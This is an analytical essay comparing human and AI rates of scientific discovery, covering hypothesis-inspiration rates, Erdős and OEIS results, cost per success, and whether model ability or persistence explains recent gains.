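Zhong and colleagues then used an automated judge to look for links between the hypotheses and papers published after a cut-off date. It linked 74 of DiscoveryRSI's 1,176 hypothesis versions, or 6.3%, compared with 5.4% for DeepSeek, 2.5% for GPT models and 2.3% for Claude.

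A link means only that the later paper contains something useful for developing or testing the hypothesis, such as an experimental design, a measurement or a gap in the evidence. The paper doesn't have to support the hypothesis, and its authors may never have seen it. Zhong and colleagues call the result an "inspiration rate", but acknowledge that they have no evidence that the hypotheses inspired anyone.

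The count of 74 also overstates the evidence. The judge, GPT-6 Luna, made 145 successful judgements, which the researchers applied to 903 hypothesis versions because many versions led to identical comparisons. Each judgement therefore covered about six versions on average, so if the positive judgements were typical, the 74 links would rest on only about a dozen of them.

The differences between models are even less reliable. The collection of papers ended in mid-October 2026. Zhong and colleagues counted papers from April 2025 onward for Qwen, the model family DiscoveryRSI is based on, but only from May 2026 onward for Claude Opus 5 and from September 2026 onward for DeepSeek. DiscoveryRSI's hypotheses could thus apparently be matched against about 18 months of papers, compared with about five months for Claude's. The April 2025 date is also a provisional estimate, so the model may have seen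 some of the "later" papers in training.

A hypothesis reached the judge only if it shared at least three significant words with a paper. Only 11.5% of Claude's proposals passed this step, compared with 30.2% of DiscoveryRSI's. Claude's were typically very long, and the search used only the first 6,000 characters, which often contained notes on revisions instead of the scientific idea. Among proposals that passed, the judge found links for about 20% of Claude's and 21% of DiscoveryRSI's, so most of DiscoveryRSI's apparent advantage may come from the format of the proposals. Without expert hypotheses put through the same process, we can't say whether DiscoveryRSI's overall rate of 6.3% is high or low.

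Epoch AI tested six recent models on its own research work, where it knows what good human work looks like. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) reports that none of them met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

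A model can reuse existing ideas and still make discoveries by connecting them. Relying on its first attempt is a more serious weakness, because first ideas tend to be obvious. A model that rates its own work above better work will also struggle to choose among its hypotheses, and in biology that choice determines which few ideas get an experiment. But Epoch AI's tasks come from one organisation that studies trends in AI, so they are only indirect evidence about medicine.

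### More ideas than experiments

Of the hypotheses from Co-Scientist and Robin, ripasudil is perhaps the strongest candidate for a discovery by connection. The proposed use was new, the reasoning joined published findings, and the drug had the predicted effect on retinal cells. Vorinostat had a better test, in lab-grown liver tissue, but people had already directed the system towards drugs of that kind. Neither team had reported a benefit in patients by the time both papers appeared in Nature, so even Swanson's fish oil hypothesis, with its one small trial, had got further.

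The record in mathematics is far stronger. OpenAI's October release alone contained hundreds of results, while the drug experiments above tested 26 candidates, all in cells or laboratory-grown tissue. Models have made it much easier to examine pairs, but following up a connection in medicine takes about as much work as before, so the difference doesn't show that models have worse ideas in biology.

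The slow pace of testing also means that the evidence from biology describes older models. Robin used OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7, and the cf-PICI test took place in 2024. The October results in mathematics came from a much newer model. If a 2026 model proposed a new use for an existing drug, several generations of better models would probably appear before a clinical trial could show whether the proposal was right.

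## Human and machine rates on a common scale

To compare these results with human ones, we have to choose a unit. Models might do worse than experts per attempt but better per dollar, because their attempts are cheap. Discoveries per person is a poor unit for software that can run in thousands of copies.

### Hours and dollars per success

The best human figures come from InnoCentive. If the survey averages of 112 hours for winners and 33 for other entrants hold for all entrants, the roughly 1,640 submissions took about 60,000 hours of work, or 800 hours for each of the 75 prizes.

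For research mathematics we have only guesses. Epoch AI asked the mathematicians who contributed unsolved problems to its *FrontierMath* benchmark how long the person best placed to solve each one would need, working full time, for a 50% chance of success. Their answers ranged from "one to four weeks" to "three to ten years", or from 40 working hours to about 20,000. They stressed that these guesses might be no better than noise. They also thought that between two and 100 mathematicians had seriously tried each problem. If we take Noga Alon's few dozen Erdős problems to mean 36 in 40 years, his rate is about one a year.

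The published costs for models often leave out failures. *OEIS Open* gives an average of $10 for each integer sequence conjecture that Claude Opus 4.8 resolved, but this covers only the successful runs. Failed runs typically reached a $50 limit. Including 345 failures at up to $50 each raises the cost to as much as $127 per success.

Adamczewski and Bloom report that GPT-6 Astra's two successes on Bloom's selection took 15 and 16 hours, at about $15 an hour. At that price, the $300 budget for each attempt lasts 20 hours, so the 68 attempts took roughly 1,350 hours, or nearly 700 hours per solution. For OpenAI's October release, three hours on each of 4,000 problems gives about 32 hours per group of results, assuming that failures took as long as successes.

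In the table, an estimate is a calculation from reported figures, a guess relies on an untested assumption, and a dash marks a gap.

| Who tried what | Successes per attempt | Hours per success | Dollars per success | Per person or model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InnoCentive entrants, industrial problems | 75 of about 1,640 (5%) | About 800 (estimate) | About $30,000 in prizes | – |
| Swanson and collaborators, medical hypotheses | 3 of at least 9 published | – | – | 1 every 7 years for the group |
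| Noga Alon, Erdős problems | – | – | – | About 1 a year (guess) |
| Best-placed mathematician, Epoch AI's problems | – | 40 to 20,000 for a 50% chance (guess) | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8, integer sequence conjectures | 147 of 492 (30%) | – | Up to $127 (estimate) | 147 in one run |
| GPT-6 Astra, Bloom's selection | 2 of 68 (3%) | About 700 (estimate) | About $10,000 | 2 in one run |
| OpenAI's October model | 372 of about 4,000 (9%) | About 32 (guess) | $1,100 to $11,000 (guess) | 372 in one release |
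| Co-Scientist and Robin, drugs in laboratory tests | At least 8 of 26 (31%) | – | – | – |

The unit distance proof is missing because OpenAI ran its model on "a collection of Erdős problems" without giving the number.

Success rates per attempt depend so much on the choice of problems that the ranges for people and models overlap. Comparisons by hour are harder to interpret, because an hour of a model's time can involve any number of processors. Comparisons by cost are fairer, and on the lists of harder problems models seem to cost a third as much as people, or less. These costs exclude training the model, educating the scientist and checking the result.

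The last column makes models look better than they are, because it compares one person with a system that worked on thousands of problems, often with human help that is hard to separate out. According to the change log of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, Epoch AI credited people in August 2026 with solving a problem about polynomials, although one of them had said it would be practically impossible to draw a sharp line between the human and AI reasoning. Epoch AI introduced a "human + AI" label a month later.

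Most rows also count every kind of success, not only discoveries by connection.

### All scientists, specialists and broad readers

We can make a very rough guess at the rate for all scientists. Researchers publish at least 1.4 million papers a year, and Wang and colleagues found that 11% of articles cite a pair of journals that had not been cited together before. That would be roughly 150,000 papers a year. Suppose that one in 100 of these contains a discovery by connection, and that the world has ten million researchers. The average researcher would then make one such discovery every 6,500 years. If the share were one in ten, the average would be one every 650 years, and most researchers would still never make one.

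Most scientists never try to connect distant fields, so counting all of them in the human discovery rate is like counting chatbot users who wanted a cover letter in the machine rate. It makes the human rate so low that any model with a single discovery looks superhuman.

Specialists are a much tougher comparison group. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*, each of the ten problems in the first round of First Proof had taken its contributors weeks to months, while models had one week for the whole set. Publicly available models solved two, and OpenAI's internal model probably solved at least five. The specialists had a higher success rate per attempt, which was guaranteed because the problems chosen were ones they had already solved, but the internal model probably solved more problems per week of work.

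Among broad readers, the rate for Swanson and his collaborators was roughly 900 times the guess for the average researcher.

OpenAI's October release contained about 234 full solutions. If one in 20 connected distant fields, which is a guess, the release made about 12 such connections, four times as many as Swanson's group made in two decades. In medicine, Swanson's group is ahead, because nobody has yet confirmed a model's hypothesis in patients.

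### Three fields and three hundred

A poor human baseline can also make the missing discoveries more puzzling. If people rarely connect fields because each person knows only a few, a model trained on hundreds should make far more discoveries than any person. This is the strongest answer to the objection that people can't connect fields either.

By Hanson's formula, someone who knows three fields has three pairs to connect, while a mind that knows 300 has 44,850, or 14,950 times as many. Suppose an expert in three fields makes one discovery by connecting two of them in a 40-year career, or 0.025 a year. If yield depends only on the number of pairs known, the mind that knows 300 fields should make 0.025 × 14,950, or about 374 a year. A few months without a discovery would then show that something was wrong with that mind.

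Now suppose that yield depends on hours of attention. The broader mind has no more hours than the expert, so it must either spread them thinly or ignore nearly all its pairs. Like the expert, it makes about one discovery in 40 years. Breadth then helps only with choosing what to work on. If its best pairs were ten times as fruitful as the expert's and it could recognise them, it would make one discovery every four years.

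The truth could lie in between, with diminishing returns to the time spent on each pair. If a pair's yield grows with the square root of the hours spent on it, total yield grows with the square root of the number of pairs. The broader mind would then make about 122 times as many discoveries as the expert, or three a year.

Most of the human evidence favours attention over breadth. Students in the fortress experiments often knew the story they needed but used it only after a hint. Swanson could search all of Medline, yet he and his collaborators published only about one hypothesis every two years. InnoCentive's winners spent over three times as long on their solutions as other entrants but did not list more scientific interests. Only Hanson's account of his own career clearly favours breadth.

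The unit distance problem gives some support to both, since breadth would have helped with one of Bloom's four conditions and attention with the other three. According to *Understanding AI*, AI models have broader knowledge than any person and are more willing to work through approaches that probably won't succeed.

In *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski found that giving models an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers did not help them resolve more conjectures, but spending ten times as much per conjecture raised the share they resolved by about ten percentage points. The models may have been trained on many of those papers, so the experiment shows only that the library didn't help models that already had extensive knowledge.

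Breadth matters less if copies are cheap. Even if only attention counts, 14,950 copies of the expert would make 374 discoveries a year, provided they didn't duplicate each other's work. At $15 an hour for 2,000 hours each, they would cost about $450 million a year.

### What zero successes prove

If each of n independent attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n. So after n attempts with no successes, we can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 3/n.

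Four of the five models that Adamczewski and Bloom tested solved none of the 68 conjectures. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on each one's true success rate is about 3/68, or 4.4%, so any of the four could have a true rate above the 3% that GPT-6 Astra scored. Lean may also have held them back. The unit distance proof runs to 18 pages, but a Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

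The rule applies only to independent attempts at comparable problems. A hundred failures on one impossible problem tell us nothing about the others.

To apply it to 2022 to 2025, we need to know how many attempts people made. Ordinary chats don't count as attempts, because hardly any give the model an open problem or a pair of fields to connect. Counting 30 million serious users as one attempt each would therefore make the success rate too low, at less than one in ten million.

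Nobody knows whether people made closer to 100 serious attempts or 1,000. If they made 100 and all failed, the success rate could still have been 3%, the same as GPT-6 Astra's on Bloom's selection in 2026. If they made 1,000 and all failed, the rate would be below 0.3%, which would be a real sign of weakness unless the problems were unusually hard.

Unreported successes weaken the evidence further. If people recognise and publish only one success in ten, hearing of none in n attempts puts the rate below about 30/n. Demski's story about the chemist, if true, is a success that almost went unreported.

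The lack of discoveries is therefore weak evidence about what models could do when asked, but stronger evidence about what they did unasked. Tens of millions of people gave models a chance to point out a connection, as a well-read doctor might when a patient mentions headaches, and hardly anyone reported that one did.

### Better models or more serious attempts

In April 2025, Alexander and Kokotajlo thought that a lack of trying explained much of the absence of machine discoveries. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Alexander said of his scheme for comparing every combination of words, "I just don't think we've even tried that." Kokotajlo said much the same about systems for finding scientific connections, but answered "Maybe" when Patel replied, "I think Google DeepMind tried this."

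Patel didn't name a project, but Google DeepMind had built FunSearch, and Google's Co-Scientist had already proposed the right answer about cf-PICIs. Both produced something, so neither is a good example of trying and failing. They suggest that there were few serious attempts, not that models were bound to fail.

If lack of trying was the main problem, the same model should do much better when it is pushed to keep working. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a simple program that keeps a model working on a Lean proof until it succeeds or runs out of money. Gemini 3.1 Pro was given six open Erdős problems that a Google DeepMind system had already solved. One attempt with detailed prompts did better than six attempts with one-line prompts, where each attempt had a $150 limit. The detailed prompts told the model not to give up just because a problem was open, but they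 also explained the tools and the rules for a valid proof, so persistence may not explain all of the improvement.

Other cases fit this explanation. When Epoch AI first gave its unsolved problems to GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think, the models sometimes recognised a problem as open and gave up. Later, GPT-5.4 Pro solved one that its authors had tried and failed to solve several times since 2019. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that three other models then also solved it when run in a system built for longer attempts. According to Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a question about networks that had been open for more than 50 years, after OpenAI told it not to give up.

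If ability was the main problem, newer models should succeed where older ones fail on the same problems with the same budget. GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures that four older models failed to solve. Luck is a less likely explanation because Astra succeeded in all ten attempts at them that Adamczewski and Bloom recorded, each time for less than $300. The older models, also with $300 per attempt, failed in all eight of theirs. Some of Astra's extra runs used a different setup, but a larger budget can't explain the gap.

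Moalla and colleagues also ran successive versions of Claude Opus in their program on the 12 problems of a 2025 university competition. Opus 4.5 solved seven for a total of $1,429. Opus 4.8, released about six months later, solved all 12 for about $94. The newer model's training data may have included solutions, and the two runs used different Lean versions of the problems, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks.

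OpenAI's internal model outperformed public models in First Proof, but this result doesn't separate the two explanations, because people chose the best of a few attempts for some problems, according to OpenAI's *First Proof submissions*.

How much a model's ability matters seems to depend on the difficulty of the problem. On a sample of 100 little-studied conjectures from *OEIS Open*, the two newest models resolved 43% and 44%, only a few percentage points more than the previous generation. Older models could already solve problems like these, so the main change was that someone gave them to a model. On Bloom's selection, the older models used their full budgets and solved nothing, so a better model made the difference there.

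The two explanations also overlap, because training can make a model more persistent. In 2025, Kokotajlo partly blamed training, though he thought it would be "really gnarly" to build a training environment for scientific discovery. Such an environment is easiest to build for mathematics, because a computer can check the proofs. *LLM Daydreaming* offers another explanation, that models can't learn from experience after training. That can't have been an absolute barrier, because most of OpenAI's October results came from a single agent answering a single prompt.

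None of these comparisons includes a model from 2023, so they can't show what the models Patel first asked about would have done with a 2026 budget and 2026 prompts. They also test a narrower kind of search than the one Alexander and Gwern had in mind. The models in these runs tried to solve problems that people had already stated, and did not go through pairs of facts looking for connections nobody had asked about.
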